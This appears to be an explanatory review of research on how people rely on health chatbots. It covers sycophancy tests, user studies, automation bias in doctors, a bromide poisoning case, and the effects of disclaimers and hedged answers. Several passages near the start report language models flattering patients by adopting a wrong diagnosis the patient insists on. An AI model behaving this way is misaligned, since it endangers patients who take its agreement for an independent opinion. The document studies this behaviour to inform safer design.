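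Models have a clearer bias towards the user's opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. So a chatbot can lean towards what the user already believes even though it has no stake in the answer.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine language models on 1,391 cases. Each model read a patient's account of their symptoms and listed the five most likely diagnoses. The patient, played by another language model, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three more turns without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's wrong diagnosis their top one 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% of the time when it was plausible.

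The newest models did better. Manoranjan and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because the two most popular chatbots provide them to free users. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have a disease the researchers made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 2.8% of the time, whereas one older model agreed half the time.

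GPT-5.6 Luna was less steady than these figures suggest. When the patient expressed a plausible but wrong belief, it changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to something other than what the patient believed. Some changes may have been improvements, since many cases were very hard and the first answer could have been wrong. But the patient had given no new evidence to justify a change.

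The models gave way most often, 43.0% of the time, to patients who said that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years. Some West Health respondents turned to AI after a provider had dismissed them. If they mention that history, the AI may be especially likely to agree with them, which could feel like a fair hearing at last. Manoranjan and colleagues didn't test doctors, who may also give way to an insistent patient.

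In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. The rate was 16.6% for questions about disease prevalence and risk factors, and 1.8% to 5.5% for other kinds of questions.

A user can influence the answer without arguing. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the case description played down the symptoms. If the system otherwise gave such advice 10% of the time (an invented baseline), playing down the symptoms would raise that to about 57%. The man with the tight chest might well write that it's probably just something he ate. He could then take the chatbot's reply as an impartial opinion when it partly reflects his own guess.

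People may be right to think that AI is fairer than clinicians about race and sex on some questions, and pain treatment is the best example. But two-thirds of the Americans Pew surveyed in 2022 would not want AI to help decide their pain medication after surgery. People's trust in a chatbot is more likely to be misplaced when they have told it what they think is wrong with them.

### Whether people notice the bias

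Bias in AI would do less harm if people could notice it. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) ran three experiments with 769 people to test whether they can. Participants looked at the pictures used to train a system that recognises emotions in faces. In some versions, nearly everyone who looked happy was White and nearly everyone who looked sad was Black, so the system might learn to treat race as a sign of emotion.

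Most participants noticed nothing wrong. They generally began to suspect bias only when they saw the system make more mistakes with one race than the other. Black participants were more likely to notice a problem in the pictures, mainly when all the unhappy faces were Black. In Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Sundar says that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't". The experiments are better evidence that people miss bias than that they trust AI to be neutral, because people can overlook a pattern in a set of photographs without believing anything about machines.

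People who get health advice from a chatbot have even less evidence for judging whether it is biased. They never see its training data or its mistakes with other patients, and it was mistakes that made Chen and colleagues' participants suspicious. A woman who gets a reply suggesting that her chest pain is anxiety can't tell whether a man with the same symptoms would have been told it could be his heart. She may remember a doctor's impatient tone from years ago, while the chatbot's polite tone gives her no similar reason to suspect bias.

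Sycophancy is probably even harder to notice, because agreement doesn't feel like bias to the user. He could check for it by asking about the same symptoms in two separate conversations, saying in one that he thinks it's indigestion and in the other that he's afraid it's his heart. If the advice changes with his opinion, he shouldn't treat the first answer as an independent view, though advice that stays the same could still be wrong.

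## Who follows wrong advice, and how often

Experiments on labels, wording and perceived bias have mostly asked people what they think of health advice, but overreliance depends on what they do with it. Several recent studies recorded decisions as well as opinions. Some deliberately gave people wrong advice, and people followed it fairly often. People also failed to use much of the correct advice, which is a separate problem from overreliance and needs a different remedy.

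### Why accurate models gave people little help

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to work out what was wrong with an imaginary patient and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios. One was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another was about a new mother who was always breathless and exhausted, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

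The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than those who chose their own source, usually a search engine, and may have done worse at naming the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines named it correctly more than 40% of the time.

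The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). People often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes about half of the mistakes to users. One participant described severe stomach pains without saying where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones.

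A few words could change the advice completely. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. The other mentioned a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised resting in a dark room. Following that advice could have killed a real patient. Someone who doesn't know that a sudden onset is a danger sign has no particular reason to mention it.

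*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy case in a medical test the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic, in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history. In 66 cases, this diagnosis matched the one they finally accepted. A chatbot that answers straight away skips the questions doctors rely on most to reach a diagnosis.

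Newer models have replaced all three that Bean and colleagues tested in late 2024. OpenAI figures reported by The Star suggest that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the study. This should help, since missing information was a large part of the problem. It may help less with the choice of action, which the models often got wrong even when given the whole scenario. The man with the tight chest needs to know whether to go to hospital more than he needs the name of his condition. In the more recent Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's advice still wasn't urgent enough in about half of the emergencies.

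The scenarios were also made up. A person in real pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about a stranger's, or might be too frightened to describe it well, so it is hard to say whether the study understates or overstates how well chatbots perform in ordinary use.

### Good advice lost and bad advice accepted

These results are not necessarily evidence of overreliance, because people can also do badly by rejecting good advice. Science News reports that participants sometimes ignored a chatbot's correct diagnosis. According to the University of Oxford, replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and people struggled to tell them apart.

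Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people use a chatbot and 34 end up with the right diagnosis. The chatbot may have given 64 people the right diagnosis, which 30 of them rejected for another, and given the other 36 a wrong diagnosis, which they accepted. Or it may have given only 34 people the right diagnosis, and all 100 accepted what it told them.

Both versions score 34%, but the first has 30 cases of underreliance and 36 of overreliance, while the second has 66 cases of overreliance and none of underreliance. Telling everybody to trust the chatbot less might help in the second version, but in the first it could lead more people to reject a correct diagnosis. Bean and colleagues' headline percentages fit either version, or something in between.

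People choosing a course of action would have been right 56.3% of the time if they had all given the model the complete scenario and done exactly what it recommended. That is more often than they were actually right, but they would also have followed every piece of wrong advice.

### Wrong advice with a written explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of mistake much better. Its 623 participants, who had no medical training, looked at photographs of skin and judged whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

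Each participant judged 12 photographs, both with and without an AI's suggestion. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

The researchers also varied what people saw with the AI's answer. One group saw only how confident the AI was. The others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

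| What came with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made the gain about 1.6 times as large, and the loss about 1.4 times as large, as when only confidence was shown. People followed the AI more when it gave a written explanation, but they got no better at judging when to follow it. Even explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor helped persuade them. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

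All four groups knew that the advice came from an AI, so a general belief that machines are neutral can't easily explain why the written explanation had the largest effect. That result would be expected if wording matters more than the source. Perceived neutrality might still account for some of the 14.6-point loss among people who got no explanation, but they may instead have guessed that the AI was better at the task than they were.

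People's average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, but copying all its answers would have given them 83.3%. Like Skitka's students with the flight simulator, they relied on the aid too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right.

Most of the six-point overall improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those rose by only about one point. Someone worried about a changing mole mainly needs help not missing a cancer, and the AI made little difference to that on average.

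Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was correct, which meant they were wrong both times the AI was wrong. These people had been less accurate without the AI than everyone else (65.8% compared with 72.5%). In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou concludes that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be misled.

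That conclusion is plausible, but the definition probably exaggerates the link. Someone who is bad at judging moles can get both photographs wrong without deferring to the AI. A person who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would get both wrong a quarter of the time, and would then count as deferential. Each participant saw only two wrong suggestions, so the researchers couldn't reliably tell such a person from one who believed everything the AI said.

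### People who say they depend on AI

Habit may matter as well as knowledge. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) studied "learned dependency," a habit of relying on AI that grows as people find it useful. They ran one experiment with 338 college students and another with 563 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

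Participants saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o. The researchers randomly decided whether the AI version was accurate or got important medical details wrong, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Participants then rated their trust in the AI version on a five-point scale. They had also answered questions about how much they depended on AI.

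In both experiments, people trusted the accurate version more on average, but the difference was smaller among those who said they depended on AI. In the second experiment, people with average dependency trusted the accurate version only 0.20 points more, even though they could compare it with the hospital's own text. The researchers estimate that this difference falls to zero for someone who scores about 0.44 points above average on the five-point dependency scale.

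Above that level, the same estimates imply that people trusted the wrong version more, which is hard to explain if they were reading carefully. The workers earned 50 cents each, and some may have clicked through without comparing the texts, so the exact point where the gap disappears shouldn't be taken too seriously.

Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned accuracy but not dependency, so they can't show that dependency causes poor judgment. People who already trust AI may come to depend on it, and people who read less carefully may prefer tools that do the reading for them. The questionnaires for dependency and trust also overlapped. In the first experiment, statistical checks couldn't properly separate the two, and in the second, one of the trust items was "I trust AI tools". The researchers measured dependency only once, so they didn't observe anyone becoming dependent.

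Still, habit is a serious alternative explanation to perceived neutrality. A woman who has had 200 useful answers from a chatbot about recipes, tax and her son's homework may accept its answer about a medicine without asking herself whether it has a motive. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare heavy AI users who think it is biased with other heavy users. If both groups accept wrong answers equally often, perceived neutrality has little effect. Ahmed and colleagues measured trust rather than decisions, so their experiments can't show how often either group would act on wrong answers.

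### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Testing doctors can help show whether overreliance comes only from a lack of knowledge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors.

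Doctors given error-free AI recommendations got the top diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given errors in half of their recommendations. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered accuracy in those cases by about 29 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

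Some of that loss may not come from believing wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues compared doctors who got wrong recommendations with doctors who got right ones, and had no group without AI. Suppose a doctor can't work out a case and rejects ChatGPT's wrong answer. He still scores lower than he would have in the other group, where ChatGPT would have given him the right answer. The difference between the groups therefore includes the help that some doctors missed as well as the harm that wrong advice did.

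This may also explain why the doctors in the skin study did so much better. Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs and compared their answers with and without AI. Wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. But without AI the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. They may have resisted the bad advice, or they may have swapped one wrong answer for another.

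Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that experience protects people, though the students' weaker skills could again explain some of the difference.

A study of 27 radiologists makes the pattern clearer because they began with similar skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how the radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced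 readers got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

Evidence from actual clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether doctors who received a chatbot's assessment copied it into their notes. A computer model could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors who didn't receive one, and the two sets didn't differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The doctors may have relied on their own judgment, but the chatbot may also have mostly agreed with what they already thought, so the result can't show how they would respond to a serious error.

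### Outside the laboratory

Much less is known about what the public does with a chatbot's advice in ordinary life. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people about where they looked for health information and what they did with it. Only 63 had used chatbots. Of those, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had checked it against another source.

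With so few users, the margin of error on the share who followed the advice is about 12 percentage points. Like the larger surveys, this one didn't establish whether the advice was right, so it can't measure overreliance.

Survey respondents followed advice from chatbots less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and they also checked it less often. The low rate of following doesn't look like blind faith in machines. Some people may not have checked because they had already decided to ignore the answer, while others may have thought it needed no checking. The second group is the one at risk, but the survey's totals don't show how large it was.

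*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* describes a survey of 2,002 American adults that presents a similar puzzle. Respondents saw language models as less biased than search engines, but also less useful and less relevant. Among those who asked language models about health, 62% usually went to a search engine first, and only 14% started with the model. This is some of the better evidence that people see AI as relatively neutral, although the comparison was with search engines rather than doctors. It also suggests that the belief is too weak to decide where most people look first.

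The case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the physicians Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet because he had read that table salt was bad for him. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months.

Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and who was soon hallucinating. It gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

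This may not be a plain case of overreliance, because nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. The physicians couldn't verify the exchange, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so he may have received an answer that was true in another context and applied it to food. He had also studied nutrition at college and thought of the diet as an experiment on himself. He might have trusted ChatGPT because it seemed neutral or expert, or because it agreed with a plan he already liked.

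One case also cannot show how common such accidents are. ChatGPT gets more than 40 million health questions a day, and doctors publish rare and striking cases. They would be unlikely to report on someone who stayed at home a day too long with an infection, or who ignored a chatbot's correct advice to see a doctor. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none of them repeated the mistake. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found little evidence connecting AI misinformation with lasting changes in behaviour or with harm to patients. That may be because the harm is uncommon or because few researchers have followed people long enough to see it.

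### Being misled and being harmed

A vulnerable user may be more likely to believe a wrong answer, or may be hurt more by acting on it. The average harm from a wrong answer is the chance that someone follows it multiplied by the damage it does when they do.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two people to wait a week with a chest infection. A healthy 30-year-old would follow the advice 60% of the time, and following it would cause one unit of harm on average. An 80-year-old would follow it only 30% of the time, but following it would cause ten units. In this invented example, the younger person is twice as likely to follow the wrong advice, but the older person's expected harm is five times as high (3 units, compared with 0.6).

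How often someone gets wrong answers also matters. That depends on how often they ask, which chatbot they use and how well they describe the problem. The experiments mostly hold these things constant and measure only whether people follow the advice, so they can miss much of what makes a person vulnerable.

### Knowledge and literacy

Low medical knowledge is the best-supported risk factor for following wrong advice. It can make a wrong answer more likely, as it did for Bean and colleagues' participants, who often didn't know which symptoms to report. It can also make a wrong answer harder to detect, because people like Xu and colleagues' participants have little to test it against. That study's lead author, Xuhai Xu, explains in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced person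 the explanation becomes part of the evidence. In the skin study, primary care doctors were less likely than medical students to defer to the AI. Experience also partly protected the radiologists.

A little knowledge may carry its own risk. The man who ate bromide knew enough chemistry to see that it was related to chloride, and someone who had never heard of either would be unlikely to have tried it.

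Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, which isn't the same as medical knowledge. A retired engineer may know nothing about skin moles but be very good at looking things up. There is little evidence that people with low health literacy are misled more often, though it seems obvious that they would be. Yun and Bickmore measured people's ability to use health information online, but they emphasise how chatbot use relates to age and to attitudes to medical AI. Xu and colleagues measured critical thinking and open-mindedness instead of health literacy, and Ahmed and colleagues measured dependency.

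Health literacy could be linked to overreliance even if a study clearly found no link between health literacy and trust. People with high and low health literacy might both rate their trust in a chatbot at 3.5 out of 5. The high-literacy group might accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, while the low-literacy group accepts 60% of each. If right and wrong answers were equally common, both groups would accept 60% of answers overall, but the low-literacy group would follow twice as many wrong ones. Studies of overreliance therefore need to record decisions about right and wrong advice separately.

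AI literacy, an understanding of what AI systems can and can't do, did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study from wrong advice. They had 20 hours of training on these systems but still did much worse when the recommendations contained errors. The study had no untrained comparison group, so it is unclear whether the training helped a little or not at all. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, trained doctors scored 7.6 points higher when they were shown how accurate each recommendation was likely to be.

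People can know that chatbots make mistakes and still not recognize a mistake in a particular reply. A man with a tight chest could understand very well how language models work and still have no way of telling whether his pain is indigestion. Using AI a lot doesn't mean understanding it either, and Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that heavy users may be less careful.

### Age

Younger people ask chatbots about their health more often. Yun and Bickmore found a weak negative correlation between age and use (−0.16). *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* describes a survey of 2,406 Americans in which those who had asked ChatGPT about their health averaged 32.8 years old, while the rest averaged 39.1. Younger people therefore get more chatbot advice, including wrong advice.

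The evidence is much less clear on whether older people are more likely to believe it. In Ahmed and colleagues' second experiment, trust rose with age by about 0.14 points per decade, a small difference on a five-point scale. But 94% of participants were between 21 and 40, and only 19 were over 50. The laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study were 33 on average. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, which surveyed Americans aged 50 and over, notes that researchers still know little about how older adults look for health information now that chatbots are widely available.

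It is clearer that many errors would do older people more harm. They are more likely to have several illnesses and take several medicines, so advice that is harmless for most adults can be dangerous for them. A student with chest pain who takes an antacid and goes to bed will probably be fine, but a 75-year-old who does the same is at much greater risk. Studies of young volunteers could find that age makes no difference to how easily people are misled, yet leave out the people whom wrong advice could harm most.

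### Distrust of doctors and lack of care

Distrust of clinicians could lead people to believe a chatbot more, or to believe it no more than others do but refuse to ask a doctor afterwards. Landrum and colleagues found only a weak tendency for medical sceptics to rate an AI nurse as more competent. A test of overreliance would need to give sceptics and non-sceptics the same wrong advice, then offer both groups a chance to speak to a human nurse.

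People who distrust doctors may also get worse answers, since the models in Manoranjan and colleagues' test gave way most often to patients who said that doctors had dismissed them. These patients could follow wrong advice more often because they receive more of it, even if they are no more gullible than anyone else.

People without access to care have fewer ways to discover a chatbot's mistake, though there is no strong reason to think they find chatbots more convincing. When Yun and Bickmore asked people how they preferred to check health information from the internet, 40 of 132 chose consulting a health professional, the most popular answer. Someone who can't afford an appointment, like many of the lower-income users in the KFF poll, can't check advice this way.

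People without a doctor also have more to lose from ignoring good advice. If a woman dismisses a chatbot's correct warning about a lump, her doctor may still find it at her next check-up, but a woman without a doctor may not have another check-up. Telling her to distrust the chatbot could therefore harm her more than it would most people, unless she was also offered an affordable clinic or a free nurse phone line.

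## Whether warnings and stated uncertainty help people discount advice

Telling people that a chatbot can be wrong is the easiest way to try to reduce overreliance, and most companies already do it in some form. A useful warning makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Experiments have not clearly shown that standard disclaimers do this. A simple "I'm not sure" in the answer has worked better, but more detailed displays of uncertainty have sometimes made people rely on the AI more.

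### What each kind of disclosure can tell people

Developers can disclose a chatbot's limits in three main ways. A fixed disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", appears whatever the answer. Before people use the chatbot, a risk explanation describes how it can go wrong, often with examples. Stated uncertainty uses words, a number or highlighting to indicate how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

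People can use stated uncertainty to decide which answers to doubt, but they can't use a disclaimer that appears under every answer this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 100 health questions and gets 10 wrong. If every answer has the same disclaimer, each has a 10% chance of being wrong as far as the user can tell from the disclaimer. If the chatbot instead says "I'm not sure" in 20 answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, the user knows to check those 20 first, because an answer with this hedge has a 40% chance of being wrong (8 out of 20), while an answer without it has a 2.5% chance (2 out of 80).

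The general rule is:

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers with a hedge ÷ share of right answers with a hedge)

In the example, the chatbot hedges 80% of its wrong answers and about 13% of its right ones, so a hedge multiplies the odds of an error by six. A fixed disclaimer on every answer leaves the odds unchanged, as does hedging at random. If the chatbot hedges more often when it is right, its hedges will lead people to doubt the right answers more than the wrong ones. Stated uncertainty is therefore informative only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

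A fixed disclaimer could still help someone who thinks chatbots never make mistakes. A risk explanation can help a little more by identifying kinds of answers that deserve suspicion, such as those that repeat the user's own theory. But the man with the tight chest can't tell from either one whether the reply on his screen is bad.

Most of these disclosures are about mistakes rather than motives, so someone who trusts a chatbot because it seems to have no self-interest may not find them relevant.

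### What chatbots show now

ChatGPT and Gemini display a general line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*). Explicit disclaimers in the answers themselves have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 common medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025 (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

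The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and disclaimer rates varied widely between companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. But among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and 0% for GPT-4.5.

The remaining disclaimers were less common where people most needed them. Across all models and years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about the safety of medicines.

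Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of responses with disclaimers fell for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for at least 26% of each type of image, and including it would bring the average to about 10%.

A wider definition of a disclaimer gives almost the opposite result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Florian Reis and colleagues (2026) counted advice to see a professional as well as statements about the model's limits. They put 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out suggestions to consult a doctor, so the answers in the two studies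 may have been quite similar.

Advice that appears in 97% of answers is nearly a fixed disclaimer, and people may learn to skip it. More than half of the answers to the least urgent questions, where self-care or a later appointment would have been enough, still told the patient outright to see a professional. The urgency of the advice was more informative, since all four models advised more urgent care for more serious cases. It also matters to patients like the man with the tight chest, who need to know whether to see a doctor that night. But GPT-4o gave urgent advice in only 23 of its 227 answers, two of them for low-urgency cases, so it told at most 21 of the 40 patients with the most serious symptoms to get help urgently.

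Both teams used the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have seen any warning that a consumer app adds to the screen. The models they tested have also since been replaced. What people see may depend a good deal on which chatbot they use and when. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that medical disclaimers were common when researchers asked for homeopathic remedies, but their appearance seemed to depend more on changes to the chatbots than on the health complaint.

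### Whether people act on a fixed disclaimer

People may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises this possibility and a worse one, that people may take the disclaimer as a sign of openness and trust the chatbot more. The disclaimer could then make the chatbot seem more neutral, because people may assume that a source with openly stated faults has no hidden ones.

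It is not well established that warnings or stated uncertainty help people discount advice, and the evidence on whether warnings make people more cautious is mixed. Reis cites an earlier experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. But in the German sunscreen experiment, a warning about the chatbot's data hardly changed how objective people found the chatbot.

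In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot replies about five health problems, including chest pain. The researchers classed ten replies as accurate and five as inaccurate, without having a clinician check them. Some replies sounded confident and others tentative, and seven included a disclaimer.

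People trusted the inaccurate replies less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but they didn't always recognise that the replies were wrong. For the inaccurate reply about chest pain, 41.7% disagreed that it was accurate, 27.0% agreed and the rest were neutral.

The disclaimers had no consistent effect. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7% across replies with a disclaimer, and from 40.9% to about 88% across replies without one.

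These ranges can't show what a disclaimer does, because Denecke and Gabarron didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. Six of the seven replies with a disclaimer were accurate, but only four of the eight without one were. People may have wanted a second opinion on some replies without a disclaimer because the advice was bad. The one inaccurate reply with a disclaimer told a person with worsening heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous. That reply produced the 88.7% figure, but such reckless advice could have sent people to a doctor even without a disclaimer.

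The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone read the replies in the same order, so people may have become more suspicious or tired as they read. The study is better evidence that people sometimes miss bad advice than that disclaimers fail.

It also suggests that people barely notice a tentative tone. When replies were accurate, people rated how confident they sounded at an average of 5.4 out of 7 for confident wording and 5.3 for tentative wording. When replies were inaccurate, the averages were 4.0 and 4.1. People may have been rating how sensible the advice seemed rather than how firmly the chatbot phrased it. Some of the tentative wording was also weak. One reply to a person with a headache and disturbed vision began, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which sounds more like reassurance than doubt.

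On this evidence, a fixed disclaimer may make some people more cautious, but there is no good reason to think it helps them tell right advice from wrong.

### Explaining the risks first

A fuller explanation is more likely to change people's minds. Zhou and colleagues randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each described a risk, gave a sample health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. In one, a user mentions a partner and the reply assumes the partner is a husband.

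The cards covered either risks in general or risks specific to health, and two of the groups also read about how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions about trust.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 among people who had seen only the standard line and 2.73 among those who had read the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

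People who read the cards gave lower ratings on questions about whether chatbots are competent, honest and interested in the user's well-being. The cards may therefore have weakened perceived neutrality as well as confidence in the models' accuracy. A separate analysis of the question about honesty would help show this, but Zhou and colleagues report only the combined score.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence averaged 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In their written comments, many people said they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One person wanted every example to include a warning to consult a real doctor.

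If the cards made people who knew least about language models less sure of themselves, their confidence may have become more realistic. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about the models trusted them most and were also the most confident about when to use them.

The effects depended on AI literacy, which Zhou and colleagues measured with a two-question quiz. The cards lowered trust most among people with low scores, bringing their trust closer to that of people with high scores. People with high scores became more confident about when to rely on AI, while people with low scores did not. Confidence fell most among people who said they didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

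These differences come from 10 or 15 exploratory tests (different parts of the paper give different numbers), so one or two could easily appear by chance. Only the link between literacy and confidence remains statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

The cards may have done slightly more than lower trust in general. They made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions or help living with a condition, but had little effect on whether people preferred a chatbot as a companion. It would be sensible to stop asking a chatbot about chest pain and still talk to it when lonely. But the cards would not help someone who still asks about chest pain to judge the reply.

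Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people would accept or reject advice, so the cards might have reduced overreliance, increased underreliance, done both or done neither. People answered the questions soon after reading about the failures of AI, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The experiment shows that an explanation can make people more distrustful, at least for a few minutes, but not that it helps them tell good answers from bad ones.

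### When the answer itself expresses doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that expressing doubt can reduce overreliance. The researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. They chose the questions so that the AI was right about four and wrong about four.

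One group saw the answers without hedges. A second group saw half of the answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third saw half with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
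| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about six percentage points and raised accuracy by about nine. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but the changes were small enough that they could have been due to chance. People who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame conflicting information or the question itself, while those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI. People may have taken the impersonal wording to mean that the question was hard for anyone.

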